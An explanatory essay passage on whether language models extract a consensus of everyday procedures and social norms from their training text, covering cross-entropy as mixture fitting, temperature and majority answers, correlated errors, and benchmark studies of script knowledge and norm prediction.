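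### Can other kinds of text fill the gaps?

Models also train on texts that state ordinary steps, such as recipes that include turning on the oven and manuals that teach new waiters when to bring the bill. People also reveal in passing what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme themselves pointed out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and that saying a dropped glass didn't break implies that the speaker expected it to. Gordon and Schubert had already used simple textual patterns to estimate how often people do ordinary things such as sleeping or eating a sandwich. A sufficiently capable model might combine millions of such clues and undo the bias in narratives.

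The best support comes from tests on colours. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because readers already assume bananas are yellow. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that most often appears next to the object's name was right 43.9% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 40.4% of the time. After five worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%. As the PaLM models grew, their answers on the full set of 521 objects moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the word counts.

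Liu and colleagues caution that the larger models may have learned colours from longer passages that the word counts missed, or learned what "most" implies, since the prompt asked about the colour of "most" bananas. Neither possibility weakens the case for recovery, which only requires that the text contains the information and the model can use it. The prompt clearly mattered, though, because PaLM got only 53% right without the worked examples. A model may therefore have learned the typical colour and still not give it unless the prompt makes clear what the user wants.

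The sentence pairs give the idea some further support, because accuracy on likely and unlikely events rose steadily with model size. The evidence on passing remarks is less encouraging, but it comes from early models. Shwartz and Choi had five of them choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and then added statements about failed expectations. If a girl finds a bug in her cereal and "somehow she did not lose her appetite", the reader can infer that most people would lose theirs. Adding these statements lowered accuracy for four of the five models, apparently because they gave too little weight to the word "not".

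In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on captioned images. People who caption a photograph rarely say what is to the left of what, how many things there are, what happened before or what is absent. In one collection of about two billion captions, an estimated 0.1% gave usable information about spatial position. On tests of reasoning about these four things, open models averaged 54 percentage points below people. Using larger models or adding more captions of the same kind did not come close to closing the gap.

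More detailed instructions that asked for the missing information produced two to three times as many captions with counts and positions for the same photographs. Training on captions written to such instructions improved the models.

This result may not carry over to language models, because a general text corpus includes recipes and manuals, and a collection of captions has nothing like them. It still suggests that more text helps only if some of it contains what the rest omits. The colour results are consistent with that, but they don't show which texts supplied the answers. Researchers could test how much instructions and manuals contribute by training two otherwise identical models, one with such texts and one without, and comparing how each describes the normal course of a restaurant visit.

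## How next-word prediction combines many sources

Pretraining handles every text in a corpus the same way, even texts as different as manuals for waiters and stories of customers climbing out of windows. It scores the model on the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. This score determines what the model does with sources that disagree.

Suppose that 100 people each write about a restaurant visit. In 70 accounts the diner pays after eating, in 20 the diner pays beforehand, and in 10 the diner leaves without paying. For simplicity, assume that every account introduces payment in the same words, so the model only has to predict which of the three endings follows.

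### What the training score rewards

The penalty for one telling is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its ending. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of tellings with ending y, and q(y) is the model's probability for that ending. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss. With natural logarithms, four possible models have the following losses.

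| Pays after | Pays before | Doesn't pay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

Suppose 70 of 100 tellings of a restaurant story have the same ending. A model that gives that ending a 98% probability has nearly extracted a consensus, but it scores worse overall than a model that has learned nothing about restaurants and treats the endings as equally likely. It scores a little better than that model on each of the 70 tellings and much worse on each of the other 30.

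No probabilities score better than the ones in the top row. To see why, split the loss into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first part depends only on the tellings, so training can't change it. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The ideal model is therefore a mixture that reproduces the proportions in the corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) calls this a well-known property of the loss, but notes that we can't expect real models to reach the ideal.

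Most long passages, however, occur only once in a corpus. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) rewrites the loss as a separate prediction for each distinct context, where the target is how often each word followed that context. If a context occurs once, the word that followed it has a frequency of 100%, so a model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce that word.

A language model can combine many sources because it treats similar contexts alike. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains that contexts with similar continuations end up close together in the model's internal representation, so what it learns from one carries over to others. This partly replaces the step in which Scheherazade's researchers corrected the groups of sentences by hand. Without it, the model would treat 100 differently worded tellings of the same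 story as unrelated. Aboulalaâ also stresses that nothing in the loss refers to the world, so a high probability means "typical, not correct".

Base models seem to fit probabilities to whole answers as well as to single words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". When base models answered directly, the share of samples that gave an answer was a good guide to how likely that answer was to be correct. This was not reliably true of post-trained models or of base models that reasoned before answering. The result supports the mixture account only indirectly, because the researchers compared the shares with correct answers and not with the number of writers who had given each answer.

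### How context changes the weights

The 70, 20 and 10 may combine different kinds of restaurant. Suppose they break down like this:

| | Tellings | Pays after | Pays before | Doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table service | 80 | 68 | 4 | 8 |
| Fast food | 20 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

If the text so far gives no hint of the kind of restaurant, the ideal model gives fast food a weight of 20%. Suppose that trays appear in 18 of the fast-food tellings and 4 of the others, and that within each group they are unrelated to when people pay. If the text then mentions that the diner is carrying a tray, the weight of fast food rises to 18/22, or about 82%. The probability of paying beforehand rises from 20% to 66%, which makes it the more likely answer.

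Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the general rule as

p(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) f(y | x, i)

where x is the context, f is what source i would write next, and g is the probability that the text comes from source i. A consensus drawn from a language model is always a consensus among the sources that the prompt makes likely, and a single word in the prompt can change which sources those are.

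A cue in the prompt can change how much weight a model gives to different kinds of sources. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. Their model then answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site before the question, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Adding suitable domain names hardly changed the average test scores of a model trained without them, so a cue apparently works only if the model has learned in training to associate it with a kind of source.

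The other experiment, in Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the text of 16 million online chess games without information about the players' strength. A simple classifier could separate weak players from strong ones using the model's internal state, with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. The estimate of strength also affected play. The model beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish in 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but in only 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves. When Karvonen shifted the model's internal state towards "strong player", its win rate after random moves rose to 43.2%. He suggests that after random moves the model predicts how two poor players would continue, which is what its training rewards. Random moves also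 create unfamiliar positions, but that alone wouldn't explain why the shift helped so much.

### From a mixture to a majority answer

Temperature changes the mixture after training. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new q(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(z)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.54, and dividing by that gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

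| Temperature | Pays after | Pays before | Doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In 1,000 answers, the diner leaves without paying about 100 times at a temperature of 1, about 19 times at 0.5 and never at zero. At zero, the mixture looks exactly like a consensus because the model always gives the most likely answer. That answer needs only a larger share than any other, so the model chooses a version with 40% over two others with 30% each.

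Raising the temperature can't always restore minority answers, because post-training may have changed the probabilities themselves. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o gave its top answer more than a million times the probability of the next. They calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

### How a model can outperform all its sources

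Besides removing variety, a low temperature can let a model outperform the best of the experts it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues show that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 if all the experts have equal weight. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one.

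Their central proposition is that sampling at a low enough temperature beats every expert if, and only if, always choosing the most probable answer does. This can happen when the experts make different mistakes. Suppose two players each choose the right move 45% of the time, but one chooses blunder A the other 55% of the time and the other chooses blunder B. Averaging their choices gives the right move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. Sampling at temperature zero then always picks the right move, even though both players usually get it wrong.

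Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for a single expert who makes random mistakes, and for a group whose members each understand one area and guess elsewhere. In the second case, one person who knows the answer can decide the vote. If the other 99 people guess evenly among ten answers, the right answer gets 10.9% of the vote and each wrong answer gets 9.9%. But two people with the same false belief would outvote that person.

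Besides unlimited data and equally likely experts, the proofs assume a model that can fit any pattern and experts who all face the same range of situations. They also apply temperature to the probabilities, whereas language models apply it to the logarithms of the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the proofs' formula turns the restaurant mixture into 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18. The two formulas agree at temperature zero, which is the case that matters for the vote.

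For the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess and rated them by their results against three levels of Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in training | Model's rating near temperature zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its best players |

For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It increased the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

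Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity, since stronger players choose more similar moves and have fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Their measurements do show less variety in stronger players' games. But if a model of this size could not play much better than 1500, that would also explain all three results. Karvonen's largest model was the same size, and he thought it played below 1690, the average level of its training games. The experiment is convincing evidence that low temperature can make a model play better than the players in its training games, but less convincing evidence that a lack of diversity is why the effect stops.

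Abreu and colleagues, who include members of the original group, tested the voting account more directly with invented facts. They simulated experts who each got only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

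They then dropped the assumption of equal weights and had experts write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100% even when each knew only a small part of the facts. Much of this accuracy comes from who writes about each subject rather than from the vote among them, because people who write about a subject tend to understand it.

In a third experiment, a larger model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it succeeded more than 60% of the time. A model can therefore give an answer that none of its sources gave, which neither a mixture of whole accounts nor a majority vote would produce.

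### Why an average agrees with people so well

For numerical judgements, such as how much to tip, the nearest equivalent of a vote is an average. If people's answers have mean μ and variance σ², the mean of k independent answers has variance σ²/k. If the standard deviation σ is 5 percentage points, one person's answer is typically about 5 points from μ, and the mean of 100 answers is typically about half a point from it.

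The average is also closer to people than they are to each other. For two independent people with answers X and Y,

E(X − Y)² = E(X − μ)² + E(Y − μ)² = 2σ²

but each person's expected squared distance from μ is only σ². A program that always gave the average tip would be closer to a randomly chosen person than another randomly chosen person would be. This holds even if half of all people tip nothing and the other half tip 10%, so that nobody tips the 5% that the program recommends.

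The restaurant endings show a similar pattern. Two tellings picked at random agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), while the majority ending agrees with a random telling 70% of the time. Sampling the ideal model at a temperature of 1 is like picking another telling at random. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the majority ending, so its agreement with people rises from 54% to 70% although it has learned nothing new. A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may only be giving the most common answer.

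### When the majority is a poor guide

These gains shrink when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

and it never falls below ρσ², however many people answer. The equivalent number of independent people is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation for ten language models that judge answers. It averaged 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five.

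A majority vote can even be less accurate than one of its voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both studies tested votes among models. Human writers may share fewer errors or more, but the errors they share would weaken a vote in the same way.

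In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these proportions exactly would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and all the wrong ones combined the other 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In these experiments, training only slightly favored correct solutions over random errors and did not favor them over errors that shared a rule.

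Low temperature helps when errors are scattered across different wrong answers. If half the sources are right and the rest divide evenly among five wrong answers, the right answer leads each wrong one by 50% to 10%. If the other half all give the same wrong answer, the two answers tie at 50%.

Copying also distorts the vote. Suppose 60 more websites reprint one of the tellings in which the diner pays first. The corpus now has 70 tellings with payment afterwards, 80 with payment beforehand and 10 without payment. At temperature zero, the model has the diner pay first, although 70 of the 100 original writers described the opposite. Copying makes averages less reliable too. The variance of a weighted mean of independent tellings is σ², the variance of a single telling, times the sum of the squared weights. With one telling counted 61 times, the average over 100 writers has a higher variance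 than an equally weighted average over seven independent writers.

A vote also requires that the voters be answering the same question. Chess players in the same position all want to win, and some moves are better than others. The restaurant writers were in different places and had no shared aim. Those who described paying first made no mistake that the others could correct, and a story about leaving without paying may be accurate. In this case, a low temperature removes true accounts of less common events. That improves the answer only if the user wanted to know what happens most often and the prompt indicates the right kind of restaurant.

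### Likely steps and typical stories

A language model writes a story through many predictions, each of which depends on the text so far. This gives it an advantage over a list of majority events, such as the earlier one in which diners order wine and drive home. In that example, 60% of diners order wine, but only 20% order wine and then drive, which is a third of those who order wine. The model predicts the journey home after it has written about the wine, so at temperature zero it writes that the diner gets home another way.

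Always choosing the most likely next step can still miss the most common story. Suppose 60 people tell a story that begins at a table and 40 tell one that begins at a counter. The counter stories all continue the same way, while the table stories split evenly between two continuations. The most likely first step is the table, which leads to a story that only 30 people told, so the counter story that 40 people told never appears.

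A temperature of 0.5 also reduces the counter story's share, from 40% to 31%. If the program instead squared the probabilities of whole stories, the share would rise to 47%. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that the two procedures differ in general and say that treating them as equivalent is a common misconception. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that temperature adjusts only the probabilities for the next piece of text, regardless of what that piece will lead to. There are far too many possible stories to work with whole ones directly, so Karan and Du use an approximation. It made base models almost as good at mathematics problems as models trained with reinforcement learning, and better on some other tasks.

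The most common story may be unlike most stories. Suppose a restaurant visit has ten independent steps, and at each one 70% of diners do the usual thing. The chance that a diner does the usual thing every time is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. That is still the most likely sequence, since changing one step lowers the probability to 1.2%. But about 70% of visits include two to four unusual steps.

The gap grows with length. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, consider 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence is 20 heads, with a probability of 0.08%, while sequences with 13 to 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53%. Information theorists call the set of sequences with roughly the expected proportions the typical set. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that this set often excludes the most likely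 sequence.

A model that has learned the mixture perfectly will therefore write the same unusually smooth restaurant visit every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, an ideal model would include the usual number of departures. Real models are less accurate, and Ahmed and Singh show that small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long text, which may then stop making sense. This gives people who run models a reason to lower the temperature, even when they want a story in which something goes wrong.

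## Tests of whether models know everyday procedures

Since 2021, researchers have tested how well real language models know everyday procedures. The first tests used models that are very weak by today's standards, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The tasks are still useful because they separately test knowledge of which steps belong in a script, which comes first, and what readers can assume when a story leaves a step out.

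### Early tests

Sancheti and Rudinger tested whether models could produce a whole script. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a text about what happens when someone bakes a cake, in 16 different wordings, and let it continue. GPT-2 left out most of the steps, added irrelevant ones, repeated itself and got the order wrong. One list began with the cake already baked. The lists became more practical when the researchers supplied the first steps, but one list then added flour and mixed it in by hand six times. Two other models of the period, BART and T5, produced no events.

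The researchers then trained models further on DeScript, which contains 100 descriptions of each of 40 everyday activities, all written by paid writers. They tested the models on activities left out of this training. Additional programs deleted irrelevant and repeated steps and corrected the order. These corrections brought the lists slightly closer to human descriptions than the extra training alone did, but many errors remained.

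Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, tested BERT separately on which steps belong to a script and what order they come in. To test whether gathering dirty clothes belongs to doing the laundry, they put a blank between the two phrases and checked whether BERT ranked "include" or "except" higher. For order, they put the blank between two steps and compared "before" with "after". The table gives the results for 60 activities, with each row scored out of 100.

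| | BERT after pretraining only | BERT with extra training on scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the steps that belong | 1.2 | 38.5 |
| Choosing the first step | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Putting the steps in order | 63.8 | 62.9 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that BERT had captured the usual order of steps, but hardly anything about which steps belong to an activity or which comes first. BERT clearly failed to choose the right steps from candidates drawn from many activities, as only 0.64% of its choices were correct. A variant that apparently accepted nearly every candidate was correct 0.52% of the time, so BERT did barely better than chance.

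The model's success at ordering steps is less certain. The score depends on the longest sequence of steps that the model's script shares with the human one, and even a random shuffle of four steps keeps 60% of them in sequence on average. Extra training didn't improve the score. BERT may have learned the order before that training, or the score may not be sensitive enough to show an improvement.

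In *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers and models fill in a missing step. In one of their 21 stories, a woman gets cake decorations and, some time later, adds star-shaped sprinkles to the cake. A second version says no decorations were available, and a third doesn't mention them. The 251 participants read the passage about the sprinkles more slowly if the story had ruled out decorations. Not mentioning decorations made no significant difference, so readers seem to have assumed that she had some.

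The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, in more than 30 language models. The largest models, such as GPT-3 and Vicuna, had higher surprisal at the mention of sprinkles when the story had ruled out decorations than when the woman had got some. Most smaller models did not. But no model had clearly lower surprisal when the story had not mentioned decorations than when it had ruled them out. In the cake story, GPT-3's average surprisal was 20.3 when the woman had got decorations, 27.9 when the story had not mentioned them and 28.0 when it had ruled them out.

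Hong and colleagues conclude that the models could not integrate script knowledge as people do. However, a story that rules out decorations still mentions them, which probably makes "sprinkles" more likely and could hide the effect of the contradiction. A version that mentioned decorations without saying whether the woman had any would have been a better comparison. The method also needs access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers could not test ChatGPT or GPT-4.

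### What newer models can do

In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 newer models tasks much like those BERT had failed. They used 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of step-by-step guides. In one task, the model chose a missing step from four candidates. In another, it had to identify a step that had been replaced with one from a different guide on a related subject. In a third, it put shuffled steps back in order. Finally, the models wrote whole procedures from the goal alone, and a small model trained as a judge checked for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the models.

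| | Missing step | Wrong step | Exact order | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and the newest of the 12, wrote a workable procedure for more than nine in ten goals. GPT-2's procedure for making a cake was far from workable. Models from the end of 2026 may well do better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

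The scores for exact order make the models look worse than they are. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the guide at all, even if it only swaps steps whose order doesn't matter, such as greasing a cake tin and mixing the batter. GPT-5.6 Sol's exact-order score fell from 87% for procedures with two steps to 33% for those with nine or more, but its score on a measure that gives credit for partly correct orders fell only from 87 to 77. A plot graph would handle interchangeable steps better because it can leave two events unordered.

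The answer key and the judge are also imperfect. Rahmani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove unnecessary steps from the guides and reorder others, and human reviewers approved 81.5% of a sample of the edited guides. The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 82.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore don't mean much.

Temperature made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote workable procedures 84.5% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 83.0% at 1. If the model had held a mixture of good and bad procedures, it should have written more of the bad ones at the higher temperature. But Gemini 3 Flash is post-trained and reasons before it answers, and either the post-training or the reasoning could have removed the bad procedures before the final answer.

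However, a procedure can work without being typical. Few people follow every step of a good guide to cleaning an oven, for example. Agreement between models and people has been much weaker in tests of typicality, such as those in *Hey, guess what*.

### Using models as storytellers

Other researchers have used models to supply the events for a plot graph. In *Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering* (2020), COMET, a model trained on commonsense knowledge, suggested events that could connect one point of a given plot to the next. The resulting graph had many possible paths, but it represented a single story rather than what usually happens in a situation.

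Dror, Wang and Roth (2022), in *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction*, came closer to Scheherazade by generating a collection of texts. They used these texts to build event schemas, which are like plot graphs but also record who takes part. For each topic, such as a pandemic outbreak, GPT-3 wrote 30 news stories, 30 how-to articles and one list of steps. The researchers kept the list and the 30 texts closest to the topic. Their software then extracted the events and kept only those that appeared in more than one text. If the texts disagreed about the order of two events, the schema left the order open.

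Dror and colleagues compared GPT-3's texts with real news reports on one topic, attacks with improvised bombs. Mentions of relevant events made up 12.5% of the words and parts of words in the generated texts and 6.3% of those in the real reports. They argue that generated texts are more likely to contain the important information. That would fit the idea that GPT-3 extracts a consensus, since it seems to have left out much of what is particular to one attack. But the figures measure the density of event mentions, not how many different events the texts cover, and a short, generic news story would also score well because it leaves out such details. Many of the words in real reports also go to names, quotations and background.

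If a model has already learned from training how events usually unfold, it should not need stories to produce a schema. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Domain Hierarchical Event Schema Induction by Incremental Prompting and Verification*, therefore asked GPT-3 for the schema directly. Requesting the whole graph at once produced about 10 events, while asking first for the main events and then for what happens before, during and after each one produced about 53. The staged method also produced an order of events closer to that in schemas made by people.

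GPT-3 tended to answer yes both when the researchers asked whether one event happens before another and when they asked whether it happens after. To get a usable order, they had to ask separately about when each event starts and ends and how long it lasts, average the answers to different wordings, and remove any loops. GPT-3's answers contained a good deal of information about how events unfold, but much of the graph's consistency came from this processing. The prompts also included passages from news articles, so the schema didn't come entirely from GPT-3's training.

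*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* used a simpler method for its standard day, keeping an event only if it appeared in at least seven of GPT-4o-mini's ten answers. This left 11 events, from waking up to falling asleep. In the model's summaries of these events, the average person reflects on the day, plans the next one and typically sleeps for seven to nine hours. The examples of leisure are exercise, hobbies and reading, with no mention of television. Parts of the summaries read more like advice than a description of what most people do.

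In both this study and that of Dror and colleagues, software counted the events in the model's answers and discarded the rare ones, as Scheherazade did with human stories. If every answer had contained only the consensus, the software would have had nothing to discard. But a model that had learned a consensus could still vary its answers a little when sampled at a temperature of 1, as GPT-4o-mini was. The final lists therefore don't show how much of the consensus came from training and how much from the counting.

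### Are models just repeating how-to guides?

Models could produce most of these results by repeating how-to guides, without extracting anything from narratives. Someone who writes a guide to baking a cake leaves out incidents such as a phone call or a dropped egg, so the guide is already a summary of how baking usually goes, or at least how it should go.

The simplest form of this explanation is that the model copies a single guide. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How2Everything* on two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model. They continued its training on text that contained particular web guides up to ten times, then asked it for the procedures those guides describe. A judge model again checked the answers for serious mistakes. The perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point in the guide, so a value near 1 means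 it can predict the guide almost word for word.

| Times the guide appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Smaller model: workable procedures (%) | 14.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Larger model: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Larger model: workable procedures (%) | 33.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

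Training on a guide once improved the models' results a little, and training on it nine more times brought no further improvement, even though the models had nearly memorised it by then. This is good evidence that copying a single guide explains little of the models' ability. It is not conclusive, because a model may store a guide but fail to retrieve it when the question uses different words. Chang and colleagues had rewritten the goals to make them more specific, and a stronger model might still have retrieved the guide.

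Rahmani and colleagues also tested their models on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after nearly all the models had been released. After they adjusted for subject and length, the average scores for finding missing and wrong steps barely changed, but the share of whole procedures that were workable fell by 16 percentage points. Some of that fall could be because the models were less familiar with the newer guides. But the researchers also built the newer set differently, and its stated goals were shorter. They don't treat the comparison as a test of memorisation.

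*ScEdit* gives some support to the idea that models store procedures as they appeared in their training text. The researchers changed single facts inside a model and checked whether its instructions changed to match. If the model now has Ford making the Panamera, for example, its advice on booking a service should no longer mention Porsche. With one editing method, Llama 3 preferred the new fact 98.6% of the time when tested on it directly, but only 58.9% of the time partway through a procedure. If the model worked out its instructions from facts, the second figure should be higher. But GPT-4 had written the earlier steps using the old fact, which may have made Llama 3 more likely to repeat it, and the editing method may have been too crude.

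A model could also merge many guides instead of copying one. That would still be consensus extraction, but the guide writers would have done the first step by leaving out their own mishaps. The tests so far can't rule this out. Rahmani's and Chang's groups both took their answer keys from guides, and the earlier tests covered cakes and laundry, which are also popular subjects for guides.

Tests of which steps can replace or rule out others would be more revealing. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that collections such as wikiHow contain only simple linear schemas. A wikiHow article may describe several methods, but it doesn't record how many people use each one. Researchers could also test situations that people often write stories about but rarely write guides to, such as a bank robbery or a family argument at dinner. If models know these as well as they know how to bake a cake, guides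 can't fully explain what they know.

### A direct test

The most direct test would give a model the same instructions as Scheherazade's paid writers and have it write 60 stories about a bank robbery, each in a separate call. Researchers would then run the plot-graph procedure on the human and model stories and compare the results.

The difference between a mixture and a consensus would be easiest to see in optional events. Six of Scheherazade's 60 writers mentioned waiting in line. If the model had learned a mixture with the same proportions, about six of 60 stories it wrote should mention it too, and the chance that none would is only about 0.2%. If the model had learned a consensus, its stories would omit it. Testing for rarer events takes more stories, because an event that appears in 2% of stories has a 30% chance of being absent from a sample of 60. It would take about 300 stories to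 reduce that chance to 0.2%.

Comparing the support for each pair of events would be a better test of order than comparing the finished links. With a threshold of 0.6, a pair with 59% support in one collection and 61% in the other would look like a disagreement, although the stories hardly differ. A test of branches would check whether the robbers in the model's stories sometimes hand over a note and sometimes demand the money aloud, in roughly the same proportions as in the human stories. A model that had kept only the majority version would never use the less common method, so its graph would have no branch at that point.

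The comparison also needs a second group of human writers, because graphs from different people would not match perfectly either. The model's graph should count as different only if it differs more from the human graphs than they differ from each other.

Grouping sentences into events should be easier than it was for Scheherazade. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to read all the stories, merge different wordings of the same action to make one list of actions, and describe every story using only that list. Applying it to the human and generated stories together would build both graphs from the same list of events. People would still have to check the groups, because the paraphrase-detection software that Sancheti and Rudinger tried treated opening a tap and closing it as the same event.

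A mismatch could have several causes. Scheherazade's writers described a typical robbery on request, but a model also learns from thrillers and news reports. It might therefore reproduce its training text accurately and still differ from the writers. If an open model's training text is available, researchers could build another graph from the robberies in that text. Testing the base model at temperature 1 alongside the assistant made from it would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

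No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* comes closest. In that study, GPT-4o-mini listed events and then matched them to what 1,100 people said when they described a typical day and retold Cinderella. People moved forwards through the model's events much more often than backwards, so the model had the general order right. This is a weak test for a typical day, since almost everyone wakes up before having lunch. The study also didn't build a separate graph of the human accounts, and events that people mentioned but the model had left out could not be added to the list. The list was a single sequence without optional events or branches.

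## How well models predict one society's norms

Social norms are shared, mostly unwritten views of how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation. Shouting, for example, is normal at a football game but shocking in church. Guides to a procedure rarely include these views. Norms are well suited to testing consensus extraction because researchers can measure the consensus by averaging people's ratings.

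*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings that 555 Americans gave in January 2023. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

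The models had a different task. The prompt described the survey and told the model to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give", to two decimal places and without comment. The researchers asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August. The error in the table is the average distance between an estimate and the participants' average rating.

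| | Average error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than every participant. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the last column, which rounds the models' estimates too, is the fairer comparison. With rounding, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5.

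Part of the error comes from how a model uses the scale. GPT-5's estimates explained slightly more of the variance in the human averages than GPT-4.5's did (91% against 89%), but their absolute errors were larger. Claude Sonnet 4 often gave the same few values, such as 1.25, 6.75 and 7.85.

### Predicting an average and giving an opinion

The participants were giving their own opinions, not trying to predict the average, so someone whose opinion of kissing at the cinema is far from the average has not made a mistake.

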